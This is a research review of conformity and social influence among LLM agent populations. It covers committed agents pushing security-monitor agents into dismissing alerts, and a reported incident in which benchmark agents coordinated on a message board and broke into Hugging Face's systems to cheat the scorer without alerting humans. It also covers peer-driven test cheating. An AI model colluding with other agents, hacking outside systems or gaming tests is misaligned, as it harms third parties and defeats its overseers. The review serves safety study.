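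*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) tries to remove both the bias and the cues. Its agents choose between meaningless five-letter strings, which appear in a new order each time, and the prompt doesn't mention a reward, a goal of agreement or an experiment. This should prevent agents from favouring a string for its meaning, but other biases may remain undetected, since Llama agents in the naming game leaned towards M over Q even though their first choices didn't show it.

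## Forecasting a population's response to pressure

A developer who runs a group of agents has records of how they respond to one another in ordinary work. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) used such records to forecast, before adding any committed agents, how far those agents would shift a population. They later removed the committed agents to see whether the population recovered.

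### Twelve monitors and two similar alerts

The agents were 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B acting as security monitors. In each run they all faced the same alert about data leaving a company's systems, and each chose whether to escalate it for human review or dismiss it as harmless. Each round had 12 random pairings, so an agent made two decisions per round on average. Partners couldn't see each other's current choice, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. The prompt offered the same points for matching as in the naming game.

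Two of the alerts concerned a backup that went to an approved vendor and agreed with the paperwork. They differed only in a non-critical log line, which was missing from one alert; in the other, it had arrived late and agreed with everything else. A single agent dismissed the incomplete alert 39% of the time and the complete one 34%. In populations of 12, agents dismissed the incomplete alert about 26% of the time and the complete one about 54%.

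This is misalignment only in the sense that the populations chose differently from how their agents chose alone. Neither alert had an objectively right answer, and the populations arguably ranked the two alerts more sensibly than the single agents did, since the complete alert gives less cause for concern.

The claim that single agents judged the alerts almost alike also depends on the order of the options. When the prompt listed dismissal first, a single agent dismissed each alert 37% of the time. When it listed escalation first, the agent dismissed the incomplete alert 40% of the time and the complete one 32%. The 39% and 34% figures average the two orders, but the populations always saw escalation first. In that order, single agents had a clearer preference for dismissing the incomplete alert than the averages suggest, and interaction reversed that preference.

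### From ordinary records to a forecast

In every run, Magistrali and Shani let 12 ordinary agents interact for 15 rounds, then replaced k of them with committed agents that always chose to dismiss. In the main tests, the committed agents also gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason, while the ordinary agents saw no reasons from one another.

The forecast is for r, the average probability that an ordinary agent dismisses the alert. (If dismissal is option A, the collective opinion of the ordinary agents is 2r − 1.) It takes four steps:

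1. Take all the decisions that agents with full memories made before the committed agents arrived. Sort them by d, the number of dismissals among the five partner choices the agent remembered, and average the probability of dismissing for each value of d. The six averages, g(0) to g(5), are the response curve.
2. Mix in the committed agents. If ordinary agents dismiss at rate r, the chance that a remembered partner dismissed is φ = [(12 − k)r + k]/12.
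3. Treat the five remembered encounters as independent. The number of remembered dismissals then follows a binomial distribution, and averaging the response curve over it gives F(r) = Σ C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d), summed from d = 0 to d = 5.
4. Find the rate that reproduces itself, F(r) = r.

The last step uses the same idea as the self-consistency equation in the two-force model, except that a measured curve replaces the tanh and agents respond to five remembered choices instead of a list of everyone's opinions.

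For k = 4, the forecast dismissal rate for ordinary agents is r = 0.654. If eight ordinary agents dismiss at that rate and four committed agents always dismiss, then φ = (8 × 0.654 + 4)/12 = 0.769. An ordinary agent would then remember five dismissals 27% of the time, four 40%, three 24%, two 7%, and fewer about 1%. Weighting the recorded responses by these shares gives 0.654 again, so the population should stay at that level. When Magistrali and Shani ran the attack, the ordinary agents dismissed at an average rate of 0.658.

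### How accurate the forecasts were

They fixed forecasts for three numbers of committed agents before running the attacks.

| Committed agents out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

All three forecasts were off by less than 0.8 percentage points. Magistrali and Shani had set a tolerance of five points, which is lenient, because guessing 65% every time would also have passed. That guess would have been off by 2.9 points on average, and interpolating between the results of other attacks, with one, three and six committed agents, would have been off by 1.8, compared with 0.6 for the forecasts. Magistrali and Shani had seen those other attacks when they chose the type of model, but they used no decisions made under attack to build the response curve.

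Some of this accuracy was luck, because two errors mostly cancelled. With four committed agents, the ordinary agents dismissed more often than the curve implied for their memories, which alone would have put the result 2.2 points above the forecast. But their memories contained fewer dismissals than the binomial distribution implied, which lowered the result by 1.7 points. Eight further runs with four committed agents, on different hardware, gave a rate of 63.3%, which is 2.5 points below the first result. This gap is bigger than any of the three errors in the table.

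The same curve, recorded in populations of 12, also predicted how larger populations responded. These forecasts include a small correction because an agent can't be its own partner. The table shows the cases where half the population was committed.

| Agents | Committed | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| 24 | 12 | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| 48 | 24 | 70.7% | 67.4% |

Magistrali and Shani ran ten such tests with different sizes and numbers of committed agents. Every forecast was within five points but too high, by about three points under attack and less than one point otherwise. As in the naming game, the prompt doesn't grow with the population, so it isn't surprising that the curve transfers. The consistent overprediction is more of a problem for anyone relying on the margins of error. In eight of 12 conditions (the ten tests plus two hardware checks), the observed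 rate fell below the range of the model's own simulations.

The method did much worse on the alert with the missing log line. After thirty rounds with six committed agents, the forecast was 47.8% and the observed rate was 59.6%. The response curve for this alert may explain the error. The last two columns below are calculated from the forecast equation.

| Remembered dismissals | Probability of dismissing | Share of memories without committed agents | Share with six committed agents |
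|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 25% | Under 1% |
| 1 | 22% | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 27% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 | 35% | 8% | 25% |
| 4 | 49% | 1% | 40% |
| 5 | 66% | Under 1% | 26% |

Under attack, about two thirds of memories should contain four or five dismissals. Such memories were so rare in ordinary operation that the estimates for them rest on 97 and 11 decisions. Any operator whose agents rarely see a lopsided set of peers would have this problem, because its records would contain few examples of the situations that an attack would create.

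### Measuring agents where they work

Magistrali and Shani also tried to forecast the population's behavior without running the full population. They gave a single agent invented memories, varying the number and order of the dismissals and the agent's own past choices, and simulated a population from its answers. For the complete alert, this method overestimated the dismissal rate by 18 points even before any attack. De Marzo and colleagues had more success with single agents, but their agents had no memories that needed to be simulated.

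Other work suggests that response curves measured in one setting may not predict behaviour in another. Yang found that an agent's response to one neighbour poorly predicted its behaviour in a group. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, had networks of 1,000 Mistral 7B agents decide whether to share political posts. Agents that saw 2 of their 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while those that saw 20 of 100 contacts share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Using one average curve that ignored the number of contacts, they forecast that a handful of initial sharers would be enough for posts to spread through the most uneven network, but the real populations needed roughly 5% to 15% of agents to share at the start. Forecasts from separate curves for each number of contacts came close to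 the real outcomes.

The topic also affects the forecast. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) measured how Llama 3.1 8B responded to messages about 17 claims, mostly on climate. The forecast was that populations of 32 agents would always escape a false consensus if each agent read fewer than about six of the others. But even when three quarters of the agents started out right, the right answer won in only 28% to 45% of runs. The influence of each message had carried over to the new claims, but the bias had not. Llama leaned towards whatever a claim affirmed, true or false, by an amount that varied with the wording. Once Fukushima put in each claim's own bias, the same equations reproduced the results. On a second model, Qwen3 8B, forecasts based on claim-by-claim measurements matched 15 of 16 conditions.

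So an operator would need a new curve for each kind of decision. Logs make that fairly easy, as long as the agents' answers vary enough to show a response. Magistrali and Shani couldn't extend their forecasts to other models because the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models they screened were almost certain about nearly every alert, which left little variation to measure. That certainty doesn't show that those models would resist their peers.

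### What happened when the committed agents left

A population counted as captured if, at the end of each of three consecutive rounds, at least three quarters of its ordinary agents had most recently chosen to dismiss. With six committed agents, all eight populations in one test were captured within sixty rounds.

Chance explains much of this apparent tipping point. With six ordinary agents left, five must dismiss to meet the threshold. If each does so independently 69% of the time, at least five will be dismissing at the end of about 40% of rounds. One of the eight populations without committed agents also met the criterion.

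To test recovery, Magistrali and Shani replaced six committed agents with fresh ordinary ones after either five or thirty rounds of pressure. Thirty rounds later, the average dismissal rate was 52.9% after the short attack (52.9% before it) and 53.1% after the long one (54.3% before it). However, only five of the eight populations in each set ended within five points of their own starting level. When they removed the committed agents without replacing them, all four populations left the captured state but re-entered it about fifty rounds later, perhaps because a group of six fluctuates more.

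Comparing the effects of brief and prolonged pressure can help show whether a population has one stable state or two. If it has two, it may return to its original state after brief pressure, but longer pressure may push it past the dividing point and into the other. If it has only one, the duration shouldn't matter in the end. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, saw something like the first pattern in a simulated debate about abortion, where 80 committed agents opposed the majority among 200 agents modelled on Reddit users. Withdrawing the 80 after ten rounds left opposition one point higher than it would otherwise have been, and withdrawing them after thirty left it 5.5 points higher. The difference is small, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

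### Why a shallow curve means recovery

Suppose two copies of the security population dismiss the complete alert at rates ten points apart. In the copy with the higher rate, each of an agent's five remembered encounters is ten points more likely to be a dismissal, so agents remember half a dismissal more on average. On the measured curve, one extra remembered dismissal raises the probability of dismissing by at most 18.1 points. The extra half therefore leaves a gap of at most about nine points. The gap keeps shrinking in the same way, so the two copies end up at the same rate.

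The slope of F in the forecast equation is at most 5 × 0.181 = 0.904. Because F always rises less steeply than the diagonal, it can cross the diagonal only once, so there is only one stable state. Committed agents move that state towards dismissal, and it moves back when they leave. Near the population's normal level the slope is only 0.47, so deviations from that level should shrink quickly.

In the two-force model, the same condition is that β stays below 1. *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions* (2026) extends the result to people or agents of different types who influence one another unequally. According to the paper, if the feedback is below one at every equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium and it is stable.

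The 95% interval for the estimate of 0.904 runs from 0.783 to 1.021, so the data don't quite exclude a slope above one. A true value just above one would remove the guarantee without creating a trap, because the calculation applies the steepest step of the curve everywhere. The slope peaked at 0.61 over the range of rates that an undisturbed population could sustain.

A lower sampling temperature would also weaken the guarantee. Magistrali and Shani used a temperature of 0.7. They also recalculated the bound for 0.2, the temperature De Marzo and colleagues used, and it rose to 1.19, but they did not run any populations at 0.2.

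### Recovery here, lasting change elsewhere

De Marzo and colleagues found the lasting change described in the section on tipping points when they tested Gemma 3 27B on the gender pair. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the security experiment, showed no trap on that pair, and they list it among the models with lower conformity strength and fewer vulnerable pairs. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a population of agents that respond weakly to their peers should recover, as the population in the security experiment did.

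For one of the four climate claims that Fukushima tested first, the corrected equations gave populations of Llama 3.1 8B two stable outcomes, so this model cannot be assumed to be immune. Small models also do not always recover. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5 3B, in populations of 30 agents that had to decide whether to believe a prediction about the next day's temperature in Boston. They raised the share of permanent believers until everyone believed the prediction, then lowered it to zero, and the belief remained. This effect was largest for the least plausible temperatures.

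Part of the difference may come from what the agents were asked. Banerjee and Moghaddas asked agents that already held the belief whether to maintain or abandon it, and agents surrounded by other believers almost always maintained it. The security monitors made a new choice each time between escalating and dismissing. In the temperature experiment, lock-in could therefore come from reluctance to drop an existing belief as well as from conformity.

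The reward for matching also complicates the comparison, because the opinion experiments had none. If anything, it should have made the monitors follow one another more closely and recover less easily. We also can't tell from the experiment how much they would have conformed without the reward, and few companies would reward security monitors for agreeing with each other. Neither the reward nor the short memory guarantees recovery, since populations of the larger Llama 3.1 70B had both in the naming game and still kept their strong convention until committed agents overturned it.

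### When a rule settles the answer

Magistrali and Shani tested whether committed agents can make the others break a rule, which borderline alerts can't show. They wrote an alert with a policy that forbade dismissal if a required audit record was missing, and left the record out. A single agent dismissed the alert less than 0.2% of the time. In a population without committed agents, the rate was 1.1%.

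Six committed agents that dismissed the alert without giving reasons left the dismissal rate at 1.1%. When they added a persuasive reason, the rate rose to 4.9%. Dismissal is wrong here by a stated human standard, so the increase is a modest form of misalignment with human values. No population came close to capture, which fits the earlier finding that a strong lean protects agents from their peers. But roughly one prohibited dismissal in twenty decisions could still matter in a real security team.

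The forecast from ordinary records was about 1% in both cases, so it missed nearly all the increase the arguments caused. The response curve counts dismissals and cannot represent what the committed agents wrote.

### Letting agents read each other's reasons

If arguments can help an attacker, ordinary agents' own reasons might help the defence. Magistrali and Shani tested this by adding each ordinary agent's one-sentence reason to its partner's memory. On the incomplete alert, three committed agents with arguments raised the dismissal rate from 26% to 47% when ordinary agents' reasons were hidden. When agents could read those reasons, the same attack changed the rate from 43% to 41%. Visible reasons removed the attack's effect but also raised the starting rate by 17 percentage points, so the final rate under attack was only six points lower than with hidden reasons.

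A second experiment separated these two effects. After 15 ordinary rounds on the complete alert, the experimenters continued each population twice, once with six committed agents and once without. In a third condition, they replaced the ordinary agents' reasons with random words of the same length.

| What agents saw from ordinary partners | Dismissal rate without attack | Dismissal rate under attack | Increase | Captured under attack |
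|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 55.9% | 69.9% | 14.0 points | 6 of 6 |
| Genuine reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 2.8 points | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 14.0 points | 1 of 6 |

Populations with genuine reasons reached capture 39 rounds earlier on average than those with random words, the opposite of what Magistrali and Shani had expected. Populations with genuine reasons were much less sensitive to the committed agents, but they started so close to the threshold that five of the six crossed it even without an attack. Random words didn't reduce the agents' sensitivity, but they made dismissal less common at the start, for reasons the experiment doesn't identify, so the same attack rarely took a population over the threshold.

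The evidence is inconsistent on whether showing reasons delays capture compared with hiding them altogether. In an earlier set of eight runs per condition, visible reasons delayed the typical capture from round 12 to round 31, but in the second experiment capture came slightly sooner with genuine reasons than with none. The earlier runs also tested visibility imperfectly, because in the experiments before the second one, about one in six visible decisions had no reason, and in another one in nine the model wrote the reason after the program had drawn its choice.

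## Social influence in deployed agent populations

Most of the agents described so far chose between options that researchers had written. Deployed agents use tools, work for hours or days, and can write anything to one another. Evidence on how they influence each other comes from a security incident, a few public wikis and two social networks built for agents.

### The July 2026 message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, intending to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

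Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examines about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

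The attack was misaligned by human standards. Nobody asked for it, and agents often wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. It is harder to establish whether the agents would have done the same alone.

The board began when an agent asked for help after concluding, apparently correctly, that its task was impossible. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks are unintentionally impossible. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

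Agents quickly formed norms. They claimed ownership of shared work, asked others to hold off, and announced plans so that anyone could veto them. These norms didn't always work well. For example, one agent waited only about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky step. Personal mailboxes failed at first because nobody posted in the first one. About five hours later, a different agent, apparently unaware of the earlier attempt, reinvented the idea, and others adopted it. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing messages to prove who had written them.

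In their reasoning, the agents also referred to themselves as "peers", "the team" and "the collective". Many did work that could not help their own task, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail it. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget and pressed them to take part. When one agent tried to delay after promising to help, another urged it to honour the commitment because the result would help hundreds. It had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents taking help without giving any.

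On 11 July, participation in the attack among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. An AI classifier then labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the benchmark's scorer or access to it, 25 cited another agent's assignment or an agreed division of labour, and 21 cited helping peers or the collective. The investigators did not check these labels in detail.

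Few agents objected in a way that changed what they did. One called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept going but refused steps that could have disrupted Hugging Face's service. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulative. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some treated the board as the authority to report to.

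### Influence, incentive or shared context

Peer influence is one explanation for this behaviour. One agent expressed it most clearly when, after recognising that the attack was out of scope, it reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The volunteering is also hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. However, many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

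A second possibility is that training had taught every agent to pursue a high score by any means available. Agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, and they usually found it while looking for ways to do so. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. One researcher also noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the apparent altruism might be a trained habit too. The investigation did not cover training.

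The agents also shared much of their context. Nearly all ran the same model, had similar tasks and had read the same paper about the benchmark. This may be why they understood very terse messages at once, and the mailbox shows that they could arrive at the same idea separately. One mistaken belief may have spread both through this shared context and from agent to agent. Agents thought the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, although OpenAI had apparently set up no such check, and the attack was largely an attempt to learn more about the scorer. Agents took this belief from the paper, but the board's founder also passed it on to a newcomer.

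Agents did correct some errors on the board. They shared theories about why their working environments kept restarting, and dropped a wrong one when others posted counterexamples. The belief about the scorer persisted, probably because it was much harder to test.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give the same model the same impossible tasks and budget, and assign agents at random to one of three conditions:

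1. **No board.** Agents work alone, as OpenAI intended.
2. **Information only.** Agents receive the board's technical findings in a file that doesn't mention other agents.
3. **Live board.** Agents can read and answer one another.

If agents without a board attacked outside systems about as often as the others, peers would explain little of the behaviour. If agents with the file attacked as often as those with the board, the board would matter mainly as a source of information. Only a higher rate with the live board than in the other two conditions would point to social influence in the narrower sense. Training and shared context would both lead to similar behaviour in all three conditions, so telling them apart would require further changes, such as solvable tasks or a mixture of models.

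The report offers no such comparison. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack, so they exclude the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board. Adding those agents would help but would not be enough, because agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat and therefore to find the board. The two groups would have differed from the start. A fairer comparison would take agents with identical tasks and compare those that happened to find the board with those that did not.

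Participation rose from 20% to over 90% while the model and the tasks stayed the same, which is the best evidence in the report that messages changed behaviour. But the agents had just learned that the attack could work, and an agent working alone might have reacted to that news in the same way.

### A randomised test with one peer

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran a small version of this comparison. They put agents from seven recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in teams of three with a shared chat. Each agent had a different coding task that it could not complete honestly, because one of the task's five tests contradicted the instructions. A scripted fourth member either said that it had cheated and that everyone does, said that it had left the test failing and explained why, or said nothing.

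| Scripted peer | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Admitted cheating | 66.2% |
| Silent | 62.9% |
| Reported the problem honestly | 55.7% |

Each condition had 420 agents, so the cheating peer added about 14 cheats and the honest one prevented about 30. The effect varied by model, and peers influenced only models that did not already cheat almost always or almost never. Firm preferences also protected agents from peer influence in the tests with invented peers.

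The cheating peer also changed how agents justified cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after hearing from that peer, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Agents on the July board adopted a similar justification when they cited what their peers were doing.

Most of the cheating happened without encouragement from the scripted peer, which supports the explanation based on training and impossible tasks. But the silent condition did not fully isolate the agent, because the other two members could still post in the chat, though they were told not to discuss their tasks. A single message about a coding test is also much weaker pressure than thousands of messages from agents offering help, so the experiment can't show how much the July board contributed.

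The result with the honest peer may be more relevant to the incident. Newcomers to the board met hundreds of agents that were cheating and almost none that openly declined to cheat. When one agent did object to the email, the agent that had asked complied with the objection.

### Copying on public wikis

A few weeks before the attack, other agents from OpenAI's evaluation system had been using small German wikis to help one another with timed tests. Independent researchers later published the full record of their edits. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. The record is unusually useful because it shows what was visible on the wiki before each edit.

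Agents chose where to write, what to call themselves and how to word their notes. The probability that they chose an option was close to its share of what they could see. For example, agents chose a page that took up a fifth of the recent-changes list about a fifth of the time. If 20% of recent usernames contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers put "Scout" in theirs.

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. They fitted the rule

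P(A) = a + (1 − a − b)v

where v is the share of form A already on the page, a is the probability of writing A when only B is visible, and b is the probability of writing B when only A is visible. The constants a and b measure the agent's own habits. They added up to 0.09 on average for terms coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capitalisation.

This response curve, measured outside the laboratory, is nearly the straight line of the voter model. Its slope was between 0.79 and 0.94, depending on the kind of wording. In the two-force model without bias, the slope at an even split equals the conformity strength, β, so β is just below 1, which is too low for a large population to become trapped. Individual agents' responses may be steeper, because averaging over agents with different leans flattens the curve.

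A page with few writers can still settle on one form by chance. Suppose a and b are both 0.045 and the first writer uses A. The probability that the next four writers all use A is then 0.955⁴, or about 83%. A page that starts with B is just as likely to stay with B. The wikis did show this pattern, with two uses of a term matching more often on the same page than on different pages.

Shared context could account for some of the apparent copying. Agents with the same task often arrived at about the same time and wrote on the same pages, so they might have chosen similar words anyway. This explanation is weaker for terms coined on the wiki. When the page and the agents' recent usage elsewhere on the wiki favoured different forms, newcomers followed the page 72% of the time, which also suggests that they were responding to the text on the page. But the logs don't show what any agent read.

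Copying explains the form of the cooperation better than its purpose. Sharing answers during a test bears on human values, unlike the choice between writing "R4" and "#4" in a note, but the copying models take the sharing as given.

### Chirper.ai

Longer records come from social networks whose users are agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai between April 2023 and May 2024. Most agents started with a "backstory", a prompt describing their personality. They remembered their past activity and chose whom to follow and what to post.

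The agents showed homophily. They were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent whose posts resembled their own as to follow a random one. The posts were already similar when the connection formed, so influence after the connection can't explain the resemblance.

The similarity between connected agents' posts also increased about sixfold over a year, including among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Over time, agents' posts resembled their backstories less. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but call their study descriptive rather than causal. Agents could also have converged because they ran similar models or responded to the same trending topics. A useful check is whether unconnected pairs grew more alike over the same months.

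A classifier predicted an agent's political leaning modestly better when it received the neighbours' posts and opinions as well as the agent's backstory, with its score rising from 64 to 69 out of 100. Homophily alone could explain that improvement.

About 31% of agents posted something toxic at least once, and hostility to humans was a major theme. This behavior is misaligned with human values, but it is not clear that peers caused it. Toxic agents clustered only weakly. On a scale where 0 means agents follow one another regardless of toxicity and 1 means they follow only agents of similar toxicity, the network scored 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 for two human networks. Most of the toxic agents also received slightly less engagement on their toxic posts than on their others, so the audience didn't generally reward toxicity.

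### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a platform similar to Reddit but meant only for agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents from the platform's first eight months. As on human platforms, a few posts received most of the attention, and interest in a post faded roughly in proportion to its age. But a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

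De Marzo and colleagues attribute these regularities to agents following majorities and preferring popular content. Their data fit that explanation, but many processes produce such patterns. For example, Moltbook can rank posts by score, so popular posts may attract more comments simply because more agents see them.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence more directly and found little. Agents on Moltbook kept to their own habits and barely adapted to the agents they interacted with. No lasting leaders or consensus emerged. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. Agents on the wikis and the July board did consult a common record for their work, which may partly explain why conventions spread there.

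Another reason may be that people had told the agents what to think. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), human operators write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent with strict instructions resembles a committed agent in the tipping experiments, and a population of such agents would show little mutual influence even if the underlying models conform readily.

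It is also unclear how many independent participants Moltbook has. A security investigation cited by De Marzo and colleagues found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Agents that share one person's instructions count as little more than one opinion. The platform also had no way to verify that an agent was acting on its own.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents on Moltbook were autonomous. The software behind these agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, while human prompting should disrupt the pattern. Only 15.3% of active agents posted regularly enough to count as autonomous. Timing is indirect evidence, because an agent can post irregularly without human prompting. Still, Li concludes that people were behind most of the widely reported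 stories of agents founding religions and turning against humanity. Those stories are therefore poor evidence that agents radicalise one another.

De Marzo and colleagues reply that there is too much activity for humans to plausibly control individual posts. That is probably right for most posts, but operators can decide what their agents argue for without writing the posts themselves.

### Where the simple models fit

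The wikis give the best support for the simple models, since rules with very few parameters reproduced much of what agents did there. They also support the idea that a population's past can influence its behavior even when no agent remembers it. Most usernames were active for only about two hours, but the pages remained and shaped what later agents wrote. Similarly, on the July board, a later wave of agents found the old messages and adopted the practice of signing messages.

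The assumption that agents choose between two fixed options fits much less well. "R4" or "#4" is such a choice, but attacking Hugging Face was not among the options when the board began. Agents developed that idea through their own work, and a model that starts with options A and B can't predict which new options a group will invent.

The agents also differed from one another, even though nearly all ran the same model. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. The network models can represent such an agent as a hub, but they can't represent its ability to divide up a project and recruit others. On Moltbook, the differences come from the operators' instructions, so a single value of β and h for the whole population would mean little.

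The jump in participation on 11 July looks more like the result of a change in bias than a tipping point caused by pressure from committed agents, because news of a breakthrough made the attack more attractive to every agent that read it. Conformity may then have sped up the change, but nobody measured how agents responded to different numbers of participants.

It is also unclear whether the agents would have stopped the attack by themselves or stayed locked in. The attack produced little of use to them, and at least one coordinator seemed to lose interest. But early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. The drop in activity that followed is therefore not evidence either way.

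## Interventions that have been tested

To keep a population of agents out of a bad state, a developer can change the agents' bias, how they respond to peers, the mix of agents, or what each agent sees. Researchers have tested all of these, though mostly in small simulations and often without checking whether the improvement lasts.

### Changing what agents favour

In the two-force model, a strong enough bias removes the trap, so aligning individual agents can still help, but a weak bias may not be enough.

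In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values of individual agents still matter in a group. They built CIVA, a simulated community of 25 GPT-4o agents that work in three factories. Each agent uses about one unit of resources a day and disappears if it runs out. The factories together produce at most 25 units a day, so there is barely enough for everyone. Agents can send messages, give resources away and attack one another. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one value at a time, from a list of ten that psychologists use to describe people.

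When the prompts weakened benevolence or security in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening the desire for power kept the population low. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the margin between the stable population and the point below which it would collapse. The margin was 19.0 agents with unchanged prompts and 5.4 with benevolence weakened. Weakening the desire for power also reduced the margin to 11.2, so a value that does harm when strengthened isn't necessarily safe to weaken.

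They then varied the share of agents that received the changed prompt. Outcomes shifted abruptly when about 25% of agents had weakened benevolence, or when about 75% had a strengthened desire for power. They tested only five shares, from 0% to 100%, so these tipping points are rough estimates.

In CIVA, agents are "misaligned" if their prompts push them away from a human value. The study measures whether a community of AI agents survives, which people may or may not want. It provides good evidence that members' values affect what happens to a group, but little evidence about conformity, because agents that attack instead of sharing can ruin a community even if no agent copies another. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that scarcity makes cooperative values more important, and that prompts are a weaker and more temporary influence than training.

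### Safe-sounding talk

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested ordinary safety instructions in a group of ten agents. The agents played residents of a facility where events over 15 turns introduced sexual coercion, punishment and enforced silence. The number of agents given an extra instruction to refuse harmful situations and protect vulnerable people ranged from zero to ten. This instruction was always in English.

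Fukui scored each conversation with a "collective pathology" index based on word and formatting counts. The index puts sexual content, private thoughts (text in brackets or between asterisks) and protective remarks on a common scale, then sums the first two and subtracts the third. The table shows the difference in standard deviations between groups where every agent had the instruction and groups where none did, with negative numbers meaning improvement.

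| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

The instruction made things worse only for Llama in Japanese. Fukui also ran Llama in 16 languages, and the index improved in eight, while the other eight taken together showed no significant change. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen are hard to interpret because the instruction failed Fukui's check that it would increase protective language.

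Fukui makes the broader claim that agents learned to talk about safety without acting on it. The evidence is a second index, which adds private thoughts to protective remarks and subtracts sexual content. This index rose in 15 of the 16 languages, but it would also rise if an agent followed the instruction perfectly, making more protective remarks and producing less sexual content. Fukui treats a rise in both indices as the worst outcome. However, adding the two indices cancels everything except private thoughts, so a rise in both shows for certain only that agents put more text in brackets or asterisks.

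Other evidence for the claim is better. When all ten English-speaking Llama agents had the instruction, 37% to 75% refused during the first coercive turns. Later, when they had to make concrete decisions, refusals fell to 11% and then 2%, although agents still said they were opposed in principle. In Japanese, about 89% of protective remarks were appeals to group harmony, with or without the instruction. When Fukui then told agents to address people by name, they did so far more often, but 86% of their protective remarks were still appeals to harmony. These failures do concern human values, since the agents went along with coercion.

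### Making agents harder to sway

Reducing conformity should also remove traps. With h = 0.1, lowering β from 2 to below about 1.4 leaves the group with only one stable state. But β measures the pull of every majority, right or wrong, so lowering it should also make agents learn less from peers who are right.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the tradeoff between resistance and receptivity in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered questions alone. It then saw peers unanimously give a wrong answer to questions it had got right, and the correct answer to questions it had got wrong. Resistance is the share of correct answers the model kept, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrected.

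One study tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, four from earlier studies. Every prompt that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, and the prompts' average results fell close to a single straight line. This was true even of a prompt that told the model to judge the question on its merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name.

The strongest published method, Reflection, was tested on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. It raised resistance (keeping a correct answer when peers are wrong) by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity (switching to a correct answer when peers are right) by 15.3. It therefore improves accuracy only if an agent is right against wrong peers almost twice as often as it is wrong against correct ones. That could happen during an attack. But if an agent and its peers are equally accurate and make independent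 mistakes, the two situations are equally common and Reflection lowers accuracy.

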